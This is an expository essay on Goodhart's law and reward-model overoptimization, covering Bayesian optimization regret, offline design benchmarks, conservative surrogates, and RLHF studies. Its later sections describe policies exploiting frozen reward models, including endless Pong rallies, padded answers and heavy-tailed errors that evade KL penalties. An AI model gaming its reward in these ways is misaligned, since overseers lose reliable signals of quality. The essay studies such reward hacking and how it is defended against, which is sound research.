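The readings have a variance of 2, and the highest of a thousand is about 4.6 on average. Since half of that variance is noise, the correct posterior halves every reading. It predicts about 2.3 for the top design, which is the design's true value on average. So the objection is right that an unbiased prediction requires no further queries.

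But the best of the thousand designs is worth about 3.2 on average. The Bayesian has chosen as well as anyone could with this data, yet its regret is about 0.95 and will stay there until it gets more data. Nine further readings of every design would reduce it to about 0.15. Bayesian optimization's guarantee that average regret falls towards zero therefore depends on continued queries, even when the posterior is correct.

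The main theorem for GP-UCB already assumes the correct prior, and the errors that queries remove in its proof are ones the posterior's uncertainty already covered. Someone who accepts the objection, which is about whether predictions are calibrated, can therefore also accept the proof, which is about whether choices improve.

The prior is unlikely to be exactly right, however. Suppose the model still assumes that the true values have variance 1, but also assumes that the noise variance is 0.1. It will predict about 4.2 for the top design, nearly twice what the design is worth. This particular mistake is easy to catch without new readings, because the model implies that the readings should have a variance of 1.1, give or take 0.1, and the actual figure is around 2.

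A slightly different mistake can't be detected from one reading per design, because those readings show only the total variance. If the model assigns a variance of 1.9 to the true values and 0.1 to the noise, the total is 2, exactly as observed, and nothing in the data distinguishes this model from the correct one. The model predicts about 4.4 for the top design, which is about 2.1 too high. It also predicts that a second reading of that design will fall within about 0.9 of 4.4. The second reading actually averages 2.3 and falls outside that range more than 80% of the time, so one fresh query will usually expose the error.

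The fresh query could be at any design, not only the chosen one, because the mistake about noise affects all thousand designs equally. Second readings of a few designs picked at random would differ from the first readings by far more than the model predicts. If the model were wrong about just a few designs, only a reading at one of those would reveal the error, and those would tend to be the designs that an optimizer picks.

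None of these mistakes changed the decision. All three models shrink every reading by the same proportion, so they choose the same design and have the same regret. A commenter on Abram Demski's post *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019) asks why it matters that the score is too high if the highest-scoring action is still the best one to take. Demski agrees that it wouldn't matter if the error were a single increasing function applied to every score at the end. It matters when some options' scores are inflated more than others, because then the ranking changes.

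Suppose a careful technician measured five hundred of the designs with a noise variance of 0.1, and a careless one measured the other five hundred with a noise variance of 3. The top reading is about 3.2 in the careful half and about 6.1 in the careless half. Under a model that assumes a noise variance of 0.1 for every reading, the design that read 6.1 looks best, with a predicted value of 5.5, but it is worth only 1.5 on average. Under the correct posterior, which divides the careless readings by four, the design that read 3.2 looks best, and it is worth 2.9 on average. The wrong model therefore leads to a worse choice, by about 1.4 in true value, as well as a bad prediction.

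The *AISC team report* describes a version of this in which each action's error has its own standard deviation, drawn at random, and the agent doesn't know which actions have large ones. With true values between −0.5 and 0.5, the expected true value rises with the score at first and then falls back towards zero, because a very high score is mostly a sign of a large error. An agent that knows how the errors are distributed will therefore choose an action with a moderately high score. Without that knowledge, it will choose the highest-scoring action, whose expected true value is close to average.

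### Armstrong and Demski on realizability

Demski wrote his post in response to Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, who had proposed giving an agent a probability distribution over possible objectives instead of a single objective. Armstrong argued that if the distribution properly accounted for all of our uncertainty, "there no longer remains a Goodhart problem at all". Demski had earlier made a similar claim about the kind of error in the thousand-design example, and he withdraws it in the post.

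His main objection is that the proof of no disappointment assumes the agent's prior is objectively correct. Bayesians often rely on the weaker assumption of realizability, which is that at least one of their hypotheses is true. But even realizability is hard to defend for an agent that is a small part of the world it models. Without it, the agent's beliefs may never converge, and its estimates can stay biased in the same direction as evidence accumulates.

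Demski prefers to require *calibration*, which means that an agent's estimates match what it goes on to observe. If actions that an agent rated above 0.99 have turned out to be worth 0.5 on average, a calibrated learner will start lowering such ratings, even if none of its hypotheses explains why they were too high. It can do this without a true hypothesis, but it needs a record of how its past choices turned out, which a frozen surrogate lacks. So Demski's solution to a wrong prior also requires querying the true objective, though not necessarily for every choice. He adds that calibration doesn't help with extreme values that the agent has rarely encountered, and those are the ones that a powerful search is likely to find.

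Demski then argues that realizability might not be enough either. Suppose the true objective has a weight of 0.4 in the mixture, and every objective in the mixture runs from 0 to 1. A plan that takes the true objective from 1 to 0 lowers the agent's expected value by 0.4, but could raise it by up to 0.6 through the other objectives. Unless the true objective has more than half the weight, nothing rules out a plan that sacrifices it completely. Demski thinks the worst case is unlikely to be quite this bad, since all the plausible objectives should have a lot in common, but he doesn't know how to turn that into a guarantee.

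Armstrong agreed in the comments that realizability is needed, and said that his own approach gets it by construction. He defines human preferences as whatever a specified process produces from observations of people, so the correct answer has to be among the hypotheses. This answers the technical point, but it moves the problem to the choice of process. People could still be unhappy with the preferences the process attributes to them, and the mistake would not show up in the agent's calculations.

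Armstrong also pointed out that the calculation about weights only works if the true objective is roughly linear in resources. An agent has to divide some metal between paperclips and staples, with 51% of its belief on paperclips and 49% on staples. If value is proportional to the number made, it will make only paperclips. If value grows with the square root of the number, it will use about 52% of the metal for paperclips and the rest for staples. Armstrong expects human values to be more like the second case, or to fall even more steeply when any important part is missing. An agent that knew this would avoid giving up any part entirely.

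Demski accepted that some further assumption like this was needed, though he was reluctant to make one about resources. He thought he and Armstrong agreed that adding this sort of information makes Goodhart's law less of a problem, and that it was unclear whether doing so could solve the problem. I find Demski more convincing on the narrow question of whether uncertainty is enough, because Armstrong's best replies rely on telling the agent more about what human values are like, which requires a source for that information.

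Another commenter suggested that the agent should keep asking, which would continue the queries for longer than the other proposals do. If a plan scores very badly under even one plausible objective, then checking with a human overseer before going ahead is very valuable. Demski replied that asking would eventually stop being worthwhile, or that no available evidence might be able to separate the remaining hypotheses. The agent would then optimize hard for whatever mixture of hypotheses was left. He expected it to consider plans unlike anything it had received feedback on, partly because there are so many more of them. Its hypotheses would disagree most about those plans, and low scores under some hypotheses could be outweighed by high scores under the others.

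The *AISC team report* similarly argues that an agent that can't compute the ideal posterior will maximize an approximation of it. That approximation is a proxy with its own errors, so Goodhart's law applies again one level up. The team hopes the gap between proxy and target is smaller at this level, but doubts that adding more levels would help, because an agent that could describe the errors in its beliefs should already have incorporated that knowledge into those beliefs.

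*Soft optimization* limits how hard the agent searches. The best-known version is Jessica Taylor's quantilizer, which starts from a base distribution of actions that people consider reasonably safe, ranks them by the proxy, and picks at random from the top few per cent. A quantilizer that samples from the top 1% can't make any action more than a hundred times as likely as it was under the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most a hundred times what it would be under that distribution. This bound holds even if the proxy is a frozen surrogate that is badly wrong.

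In the example with a thousand designs, picking at random from the ten highest readings gives a design worth about 1.9 on average, compared with 2.3 for the design with the highest reading. Picking at random doesn't help in the example with two technicians, because nearly all of the top ten readings would come from the careless technician. It protects against rare, very harmful actions that a full search would find, and that protection is only as good as the base distribution.

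## What happens in design problems when a learned model replaces the real test?

Testing a single new design can mean synthesizing a protein or building a robot, but engineers usually have records of earlier designs and how well each one did. They can fit a surrogate model to those records and search it for a better design, without querying the true objective until the search is over. Researchers call this method *offline model-based optimization*. The 2025 review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* describes this method as a "zero-round" version of active learning, the approach in which an algorithm chooses its own queries.

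Design problems are useful for testing the argument because the true objective is often a simulator or a complete table of measurements, which researchers can hide during the search and then use to check the results. Also, one of the standard baselines is Bayesian optimization with a learned model in place of the real test.

### Eight tasks with hidden answers

*Design-Bench* (Trabucco, Geng and colleagues, 2022) collects eight of these tasks. In two, the goal is to design a short DNA sequence that binds strongly to a particular protein. In another two, it is to design the body shape of a simulated four-legged robot, either the Ant, which has to run as fast as possible, or the D'Kitty, which has to reach a fixed location. A fifth task is to choose the 5,126 weights of a neural network that controls a hopping robot. The other three are to design an image classifier, a drug molecule and a superconductor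 that works at a high temperature.

In most of the tasks, the algorithms are given only the weaker designs. For DNA sequences of eight letters, for example, the dataset contains the worse half of all possible sequences, or about 33,000. A score of 0 matches the worst design in the full dataset, including the hidden part, and a score of 1 matches the best. Each algorithm submits 128 candidates, which the true objective scores. Design-Bench reports the best and median scores, averaged over eight runs.

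Trabucco and colleagues explain that a model can sometimes find a design better than any in its dataset, without new queries, when the objective breaks down into separate parts. In their toy example, a design is a pair of numbers, x and y, and its score is −x² − y². Suppose the dataset contains (0, 3) and (3, 0), which both score −9. A model that learns the effect of each number separately can combine the zeros into (0, 0), which scores 0. This may also work for proteins, because fluorescence can break down into the effects of neighbouring amino acids.

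### Bayesian optimization with its queries removed

The Bayesian optimization baseline in Design-Bench fits a Gaussian process and proposes candidates using expected improvement, the usual way, but it labels them with a learned model of the objective instead of the objective itself. This is close to the building example in which the surrogate filled in its own sensor readings, except that here the labels come from a second model. Each round gives the Gaussian process new information about the second model's predictions, but none about the true objective. At best, the loop will find the design that the second model rates highest, which may perform poorly on the true objective.

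The simplest competing method is gradient ascent. It trains a neural network to predict scores, then starts from the 128 best designs in the dataset and changes each one in 200 small steps, each in the direction that raises the predicted score fastest.

| Task | Best design in the data | Bayesian optimization (best / median) | Gradient ascent (best / median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA, 8 letters | 0.44 | 0.80 / 0.44 | 0.98 / 0.61 |
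| DNA, 10 letters | 0.47 | 0.65 / 0.47 | 0.66 / 0.47 |
| Image classifier | 0.44 | 1.08 / 0.54 | 0.43 / 0.43 |
| Superconductor | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.30 | 0.52 / 0.48 |
| Ant | 0.57 | 0.82 / 0.57 | 0.29 / 0.13 |
| D'Kitty | 0.88 | 0.90 / 0.88 | 0.87 / 0.51 |
| Hopping robot | 1.00 | 0.55 / 0.34 | 1.04 / 0.09 |

(The published figures for the drug molecule task don't agree with each other. The medians for the hopping robot come from the 2021 paper on conservative objective models by Trabucco and colleagues.)

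By this argument, Bayesian optimization loses its guarantee here but can still do well, and the results are mixed. Its best candidate clearly beat the best design in the data on four of the seven tasks. On the image classifier, it did better than every other method in the benchmark, raising accuracy from 63.8% to 70.4%. On the superconductor and the D'Kitty, it roughly matched the best design in the data. On the hopping robot, its best candidate scored only about half as much as a controller already in the dataset.

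The medians are less encouraging, since the median candidate was clearly better than the best known design only on the image classifier. On four of the other tasks, the median was within 0.002 of the best score in the data, perhaps because many candidates were close to designs the algorithm had been given.

An earlier version of the benchmark also included a task to make a green fluorescent protein brighter. Most methods reached about 0.86, compared with 0.79 for the best protein in the data. Bayesian optimization averaged 0.25, with a standard deviation of 0.35 between runs, which suggests that it did well in some runs and very badly in others.

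Design-Bench doesn't include a run in which the same loop gets real labels, so it can't show how much of any shortfall comes from the missing queries. Such a run would have been easy to add for the DNA tasks, where the true scores are already in a table.

The clearest case of a search making good designs worse is gradient ascent on the Ant. The search starts from the best robots in the dataset, the top one scoring 0.57. After 200 steps towards higher predicted scores, the best of the 128 candidates scores 0.29 and the median is 0.13. Part of the reason may be that robot designs are very sensitive to small changes. Trabucco and colleagues show that changing only the angle of the base of one of the D'Kitty's front legs, even slightly, can sharply reduce its performance. A learned model can easily miss a drop like that if it has no data nearby.

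Gradient ascent did much better on the eight-letter DNA task, where it reached 0.98. The dataset for that task covers half of all possible sequences, so there are fewer sequences on which the model can be badly wrong. The Ant task has 60 continuous dimensions, and the roughly 25,000 designs in its dataset cover very little of that space.

Gradient ascent does somewhat better when it maximizes the lowest of five networks' predictions, a simple form of pessimism. This raises the best Ant score from 0.29 to 0.48, which is still below the best robot in the data.

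### Lowering predictions where the optimizer would go

Trabucco and colleagues (2021) tracked the true score of designs as gradient ascent took more steps. With an ordinary learned model, the search could do well if someone chose the number of steps by hand, but with further steps the true score soon fell, an example of overoptimization. Choosing the right number of steps by hand requires the true objective, which the designer doesn't have.

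Their *conservative objective models* try to prevent the decline by changing how the surrogate learns. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take a design from the dataset and improve it with 50 steps of gradient ascent on the current model. The result is a design that an optimizer would be drawn to.
2. Adjust the model to lower its prediction for that new design.
3. In the same adjustment, fit the measured scores and raise the predictions for designs in the dataset, so that the penalty doesn't drag everything down.

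The repetition matters because lowering one false peak may leave another nearby. After training, the optimizer starts from the best known designs and takes another 50 steps on the finished model. Using the same number of steps as in training keeps the search within the region where training has lowered the predictions.

Training minimizes this loss, where f̂ is the model and y is a measured score:

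½·E_data[(f̂(x) − y)²] + α·(E_ascent[f̂(x)] − E_data[f̂(x)])

E_data is an average over the dataset, E_ascent is an average over the designs that gradient ascent reaches, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The effect is easiest to see if the model can set its prediction for each design independently. Suppose gradient ascent reaches a design r times as often as that design appears in the data. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives:

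f̂(x) = y − α(r − 1)

With α at 0.2, a design that gradient ascent reaches five times as often as it appears in the data (r = 5) has a prediction 0.8 below its measured score. The prediction equals the measured score when r = 1, and is 0.2 above it when gradient ascent never reaches the design. For a design that isn't in the data, r is infinite and the prediction would fall without limit. A real network can't adjust each prediction so freely, because changing one also changes the predictions for similar designs.

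A single value of α that suits every task would be hard to find, so the method adjusts α during training. It aims to keep the average prediction for the ascent designs no more than a fixed amount above the average for the dataset. Trabucco and colleagues set this amount at half a standard deviation of the measured scores for continuous designs and two standard deviations for discrete ones.

The penalty acts at the points the optimizer would choose, as a query does in Bayesian optimization. But a query lowers the surrogate's prediction only if it was too high, while the penalty lowers it either way, because only a measurement can show whether a peak is real. Unlike the pessimistic rules discussed earlier, the method doesn't need an estimate of the model's uncertainty.

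Under several assumptions about the smoothness of the objective and the behaviour of the network, the penalty has been proved to keep the average prediction for the designs that gradient ascent reaches no higher than their average true value, if α is large enough. This guarantee covers only the average, so the model could still overrate an individual design. The dataset alone also can't show whether α is large enough, because that depends on true values outside the data.

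In the 2021 tests, conservative objective models came within one standard deviation of the best result on four of the seven tasks. Their best candidates averaged 0.985, compared with 0.852 for the next best method (gradient ascent on the average of five networks) and 0.629 for Bayesian optimization with learned labels. Most of that lead comes from the hopping robot task, where conservative models scored 2.06. Without that task, they average 0.81, while CbAS, which uses a generative model to keep its search near the data, averages 0.79.

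The results for the two four-legged robots are better evidence that the penalty helps. Designs from conservative models scored 0.94 on the Ant and 0.95 on the D'Kitty, compared with 0.29 and 0.87 for plain gradient ascent. Both methods search by gradient ascent on a neural network's predictions, and they differ mainly in how they train the network.

Caution can also lead to worse designs. On the superconductor task, the best design from a conservative model scored 0.44, while plain gradient ascent reached 0.52. On the image classifier task, the conservative model's best design scored 0.46, far below the 1.08 that Bayesian optimization achieved with learned labels. Good designs existed beyond the data in that task, but the conservative search mostly failed to find them.

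Yu, Ahn and colleagues (2021) approached the same problem differently in *RoMA*. They observed that a neural network's predictions are often very jagged, so a small change to a design can falsely raise its predicted score by a large amount. Their method first trains the network to predict well despite random noise in the designs and small worst-case changes to its weights. Then, before each step of gradient ascent, it adjusts the weights slightly to flatten the predictions around the current design while keeping that design's own prediction about the same.

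This makes the model smoother exactly where the search is about to use it. The adjustment still adds no information about the true objective, so it only helps if the objective really is smooth there, which the D'Kitty's legs suggest isn't always true. Yu and colleagues report the best results on four of six tasks and second place on the other two. Their average score was 1.705, against 1.687 for the next best method. (They used an earlier set of six tasks, so these averages aren't comparable with the ones above.)

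### The final test is also a query

All of the "best" scores above depend on real tests. An algorithm submits 128 candidates without knowing which are good, and testing them on the true objective reveals the best one. For the hopping robot, the median candidate from plain gradient ascent scores 0.09 and the best scores 1.04. For conservative models, the figures are 0.38 and 2.06. An engineer who could test all 128 controllers from the conservative model would typically find one about twice as good as any in the dataset, but a controller chosen at random would probably be much worse than the best one already available.

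Trabucco and colleagues also measured how performance depends on the number of real tests. On the hopping robot, conservative models came close to their best performance with 55 tests. An ordinary model needed about twice as many to reach its own best, which was lower. A better model can therefore reduce the number of real tests needed, but both methods still needed some.

These final tests do only part of what queries do in Bayesian optimization. They let the engineer discard designs that the surrogate overrated, but they come too late to correct the surrogate or redirect the search. If all 128 candidates are in a bad region, testing them won't yield a good design.

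The median is a better guide to what happens with no real tests. By that measure, conservative models clearly beat the best known design on only one of the seven tasks in the table, the eight-letter DNA sequences, where their median was 0.50. Plain gradient ascent did so on two, the same DNA task and the superconductor. Beating the best of hundreds or thousands of known designs is a demanding standard. But the median is closer to how a policy trained against a frozen reward model is used, since people usually receive the policy's answers without anyone first testing 128 of them and keeping the best.

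### What the field had learned by 2025

The review *Offline Model-Based Optimization* covers many newer methods. Some change how the surrogate learns, as conservative models and *RoMA* do. Others train generative models, such as the diffusion models used for images, to produce new designs that score highly but still resemble real ones.

Several newer ideas address when to stop the search. One group trained a classifier to distinguish designs in the dataset from those the search produced. This becomes easier as the search moves further from the data, so the classifier's confidence can serve as a warning that the surrogate is no longer reliable. Another proposal is to hold back some of the data to check the surrogate's predictions, but this may exclude some of the best designs, which the surrogate most needs for training.

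Another approach builds on the idea behind the toy example with two numbers. It breaks the objective into smaller functions that each depend on only a few of the variables. Even if the dataset contains almost nothing near a new design, it may have plenty of examples of each small part, so the surrogate has to extrapolate less. How well this works depends on whether the objective breaks down that way, which is another assumption that a few real tests could check.

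The review describes the benchmarks' DNA tasks as too easy to separate good methods from simple ones. It also warns that an optimizer can exploit the "true objective" in tasks where that objective is itself a learned model. In the superconductor task, for example, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) predicts the temperature below which each new material would superconduct, and nobody makes the material and measures it.

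Gradient ascent appears to raise that temperature from about 74 to 96 kelvin, but some of the gain may be the random forest's own error. The forest has an advantage over the algorithms' surrogates because it was trained on the full dataset, including the materials hidden from them. It also ranks held-out materials well, with a correlation of about 0.92 with the measured order. But those materials come from the same collection as its training data, and the forest may be much less accurate on designs from outside that collection, which a search may find. Gradient ascent's high score on this task is therefore weaker evidence than its low score on the Ant, which was computed by a physics simulator.

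According to the review, it is also often unclear whether a method's improvement comes from a better surrogate, a better search or chance. This concern is reasonable when the gap between the top two methods is as small as in *RoMA*.

The review considers good uncertainty estimates even more important offline than online, because new data can't correct an offline model's mistakes, and it finds that current techniques don't yet provide a robust solution. It also suggests combining online and offline methods. A laboratory could use its query budget to test designs that are promising or uncertain, then use an offline method to make the final choice based on all the data collected. The surrogate would still be frozen at the end, but it would have real measurements from the regions most relevant to the search.

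The review also proposes using these conservative methods when training language models against reward models.

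## Are the errors of a fixed reward model exploited?

In the design problems, searching against a frozen model sometimes improved on the best known design and sometimes ruined good ones. Researchers have run similar tests on policies since 2017, first with video games and simulated robots and later with language models. The true score usually rises at first, and whether it then falls depends on how hard the policy is optimized and how good the reward model is.

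### Early experiments with games and summaries

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained agents to play Atari games and control simulated robots without showing them the score. A person, or a program standing in for one, compared pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons while the agent was learning, so new clips showed the agent's current behaviour.

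In one variant, the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, and the agents did poorly. In Pong, a table-tennis game, some learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and played extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of shots. The reward model had captured only part of the true objective.

This is suggestive, but the early clips came from agents that could barely play, so the reward model had no examples of good play to learn from. A fairer test would freeze a reward model that had already trained a successful agent.

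Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018), in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, ran that test on nine games. They first trained an agent and a reward model together, using 6,800 comparisons made by a program that knew the true score. They then froze the reward model from the best run of each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. In no game did the new agents do significantly better than the agents trained alongside a reward model, even though a finished reward model should make learning easier. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse, and the predicted reward rose dramatically while the game score plummeted.

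The same reward models had worked well the first time, probably because the comparisons had corrected the errors that the first agent came across as it learned. A new agent learning from scratch probably came across different ones. In the full loop, the game score also sometimes dropped as the predicted reward rose, but only temporarily, because new comparisons could mark down an exploit as soon as it became common. Ibarz and colleagues found persistent exploitation only when the feedback was frozen.

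This is probably the most direct evidence for the argument, since the reward models were the same and the main difference was whether new comparisons kept arriving. But the damage was severe in only three of nine games, so agents don't always find a serious flaw in a frozen reward model.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained several policies to summarize Reddit posts, all against an early version of their reward model but with KL penalties of different strengths. People then compared the results with summaries by the people who wrote the posts. Light optimization, under a strong penalty, improved the summaries. As the penalty weakened, people liked them less and less, while the reward model predicted further gains. Eventually the reward model's scores were anti-correlated with people's preferences.

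The same study shows that a fixed reward model can be useful if the policy isn't optimized too far against it. People preferred the summaries of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained with human feedback to the human-written reference summaries 61% of the time. The figure was 43% for a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that their larger reward model undervalued shorter summaries, an error that a policy could exploit. They had people make small edits that improved summaries. When the improved version was shorter, other people preferred it 76.4% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 62.6% of the time. The policies did learn to write longer summaries, but length wasn't the main reason people liked them. Adjusting for length lowered the preference rate by only about 5%.

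### Measuring the rise and fall

Tracing this rise and fall in detail with human judgements is too expensive. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) instead uses a *gold reward model*, a reward model with 6 billion parameters, as the true objective. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimized a policy against one of the proxies and scored the results with the gold model.

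The team compared two ways of optimizing. In *best-of-n sampling*, the policy writes n answers to a prompt and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest. The policy itself doesn't change, but the answers it keeps come from a different distribution, whose KL divergence from the original is:

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

This distance grows slowly with the number of answers. Choosing from 1,000 answers gives about 5.9 nats, and choosing from 60,000 gives 10. The other method, reinforcement learning, changes the policy's weights and can move it much further.

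The gold scores followed simple curves when Gao and colleagues plotted them against d, the square root of the KL divergence. With the starting policy's gold score set to zero, the curves are:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Here α sets how quickly the true score rises at first, and β sets how strongly it bends back down. This β is unrelated to the one in GP-UCB. The team chose the best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, and the formula then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula doesn't hold very close to d = 0, where its slope would be infinite.

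Each curve peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β ln d − β. Setting this to zero gives ln d = α/β − 1, and substituting this into the formula gives a peak score of βd.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Distance d at the peak | α/2β | e^(α/β − 1) |
| True score at the peak | α²/4β | β·e^(α/β − 1) |
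| KL divergence at which the whole gain is gone | 4 times the peak's | 7.4 times the peak's |

Invented values for α and β illustrate how strongly the peak depends on β. With α at 1 and β at 0.25, the true score under best-of-n peaks at 1, at a distance of 4 nats, which takes about 150 answers per prompt. Halving β doubles the peak score and moves the peak to 16 nats. That would take about 24 million answers per prompt, so in practice nobody would reach the decline. For reinforcement learning with α at 1, lowering β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from 20 nats to 106 and raises the true score there from 1.8 to 3.1.

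Under both methods, β fell roughly logarithmically as the number of parameters in the reward model grew. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with the reward model's size. With a larger reward model, the true score therefore peaks higher and after more optimization.

More data also helped, though the coefficients followed no such clean pattern. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times instead of once made no difference to the gold score, but using four times as many comparisons improved it substantially, because they gave the reward model new information about the objective.

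Gao and colleagues think α and β reflect different kinds of error. Suppose a proxy score is the true score plus independent random noise, and both are normally distributed. Then the expected true score rises with the proxy score at a rate of:

variance of true scores / (variance of true scores + variance of noise)

In the earlier example with a thousand designs, both variances were 1, so each extra point of measured score meant an average gain of half a point in true value. Noise of this kind alone would never make the true score fall, so the observed decline must have another cause. The team mainly suspects answers unlike those in the training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, a reward model may keep giving higher scores for length well past the point where it helps.

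### When the truth is also a model

Using the gold model instead of human raters made this experiment affordable, but its scores may differ from theirs. The gold and proxy models all started from the same family of language models, GPT-3, so they may make some of the same mistakes. If both overrate confident-sounding answers, a policy that learned to sound confident would appear to improve, and the experiment would understate how much the policy exploited the proxy's errors. The gold model may also become unreliable on strange answers, so the fall in gold scores doesn't show exactly how people would react.

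The summarization study partly fills this gap, since people saw the same rise and fall there. But Gao and colleagues point out that labels can differ from what people want, for example when a labeller picks an answer that only appears to do what was asked. Their experiment leaves out this source of error.

### Defences that need no new judgements

Gao and colleagues found that in their set-up a KL penalty worked much like early stopping, which ends training sooner. At any given KL divergence, policies trained with and without the penalty had about the same gold score, but the penalty raised the proxy score and so widened the gap between the two scores. They warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

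Early stopping is difficult for the same reason as choosing the number of gradient steps in the design problems. The proxy score is still rising when the true score peaks, so finding when to stop requires new queries of the true objective.

The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes ensembles, which use several reward models instead of one, as a practical way to estimate a reward model's uncertainty. A policy can then maximize the average score minus a penalty for disagreement among the models, which is the pessimistic rule from the section on frozen surrogates. In a gold-model experiment similar to the one above, Coste and colleagues found that such penalties practically eliminated overoptimization with best-of-n sampling. With reinforcement learning, the penalties reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented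 it.

Ensembles do not always prevent exploitation. Christiano and colleagues used the average of three reward models by default, and agents still learned the endless Pong rallies. In *Helping or Herding? Reward Model Ensembles Mitigate but Do Not Eliminate Reward Hacking*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found that policies could still exploit errors shared by all the members.

An invented example shows why an ensemble can't detect these errors. Suppose five reward models learned from the same comparisons, in which longer answers nearly always won. A very long, padded answer has a true value of 0, but each model scores it at 3 plus its own small random error, with a standard deviation of 0.5. Averaging the five scores cancels most of the random error but leaves the 3. Subtracting two standard deviations for disagreement lowers the score to about 2, still far above the true value.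 Disagreement only measures the part of the error that differs between models, so adding more models trained on the same data wouldn't expose the mistake, but having one person read the answer would.

Neither the KL penalty nor early stopping contains any information about which answers are padded and which are good.

### Why rare, enormous errors defeat a KL penalty

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that a KL penalty can fail completely when the reward model's errors have *heavy tails*, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially as its size grows. This happens because KL divergence increases very little when a policy makes a rare answer somewhat more likely.

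Suppose the chance that an error exceeds t is 1/t². The starting policy then gives an answer that the reward model overrates by more than a million about once in 10¹² attempts. If a trained policy gives one of these answers on one prompt in a thousand and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least 1,000. Its KL divergence from the starting policy is at most 0.001 × ln(10¹²), or about 0.028 nats. At a typical rate of 0.02 per nat, the penalty is less than a thousandth of a point.

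If errors are independent of quality, such a policy is no better than the one it started from, because the overrated answers are of average quality and the other 999 in a thousand are unchanged. By favoring answers further into the tail, a policy can raise its score without limit while its KL divergence from the starting policy shrinks towards zero.

Normally distributed errors don't allow this. If their standard deviation is 1, the most overrated answer in 10¹² has an error of only about 7, so the same change to the policy raises its average score by about 0.007. Kwa and colleagues also prove that if errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the true value can become very high when the penalty is weak enough. The reward models they tested appeared to have light tails.

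Independence is a strong assumption, though. A reward model that rewards padding violates it, because more padding raises its score for an answer while making the answer worse. The true score can then fall even if no single error is enormous.

A quantilizer would rule out this trick because it caps how much more likely each answer can become, and the policy in the example makes its overrated answers a billion times as likely. The KL penalty limits only an average over all the policy's answers.

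### Have larger models solved the problem?

Two studies from 2026 repeat the gold-model design with newer and larger models. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies to write stories. Their reward models were language models that read two stories and picked the better one, some directly and others after writing out their reasoning. These reward models had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and stayed fixed while the policies trained. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on Reddit users' votes on stories.

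The judges that reasoned first agreed with the gold judge more often on a fixed set of human-written stories. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, policies trained by the direct judges reached higher peak ratings from the gold judge. A reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate also trained a better policy than a later version from the same training run that was 82.3% accurate. These results fit the regret proof, in which data from elsewhere can't replace a reading at the chosen point, because accuracy on human stories doesn't establish accuracy on the stories a policy learns to write.

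The gold ratings fell by an average of 60 points between the peak and the end of training with direct judges, and by 130 with reasoning judges. On the usual Elo scale, the gold judge would prefer the peak version to the final one about 59% and 68% of the time, respectively. Some of the drop is probably chance, because the highest of several dozen noisy ratings tends to be too high. It is harder to attribute to chance the much larger drop of one policy trained by a reasoning judge, which fell from 803 to 501. Another policy, trained by a judge that had no special training, reached 542 at the same step.

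In one set of runs with a direct judge, the weakest penalty unexpectedly gave the best results, with a peak gold rating of 1,122 compared with 357 for the strongest. Over the range tested, a stronger penalty mostly prevented improvement. The runs were fairly short, so they don't show whether the weakly penalized policy would have declined later.

The evidence is mixed on whether larger policies exploit a reward model faster. Gao and colleagues tested policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters and found that their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. In the story experiment, with reasoning judges, the two smallest policies peaked near the end of about 460 training steps, while the 4-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 320 and the 8-billion-parameter policy around step 130. With direct judges there was no such pattern, and larger policies did better. *Toward Alignment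 Scaling Laws* (2026) cites an opposite result, in which a model with 6.9 billion parameters overoptimized less than one with 1 billion. That result comes from methods such as direct preference optimization, which train the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), these methods still show a similar decline at high KL divergence.

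Two findings also cast doubt on the gold judge in the story experiment. One policy, at its peak rating, began 94% of its stories with the same line, which human readers would probably dislike. Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare stories from the two kinds of policy. It chose the story from the policy trained with direct judges in only 42 of 80 cases, so the advantage of direct judges may partly be specific to the gold judge.

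The other study, *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026), measures how much optimization a given amount of data can support. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. They then used each proxy to choose the best of up to 8,192 answers, without training any policies, and recorded the highest gold score its choices reached.

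The peak gain grew roughly in line with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons. This is very slow growth, since going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises √(ln M) by only about 40%. (For the smallest proxies, ln M fitted almost equally well, so the exact formula is less certain than the slowness.)

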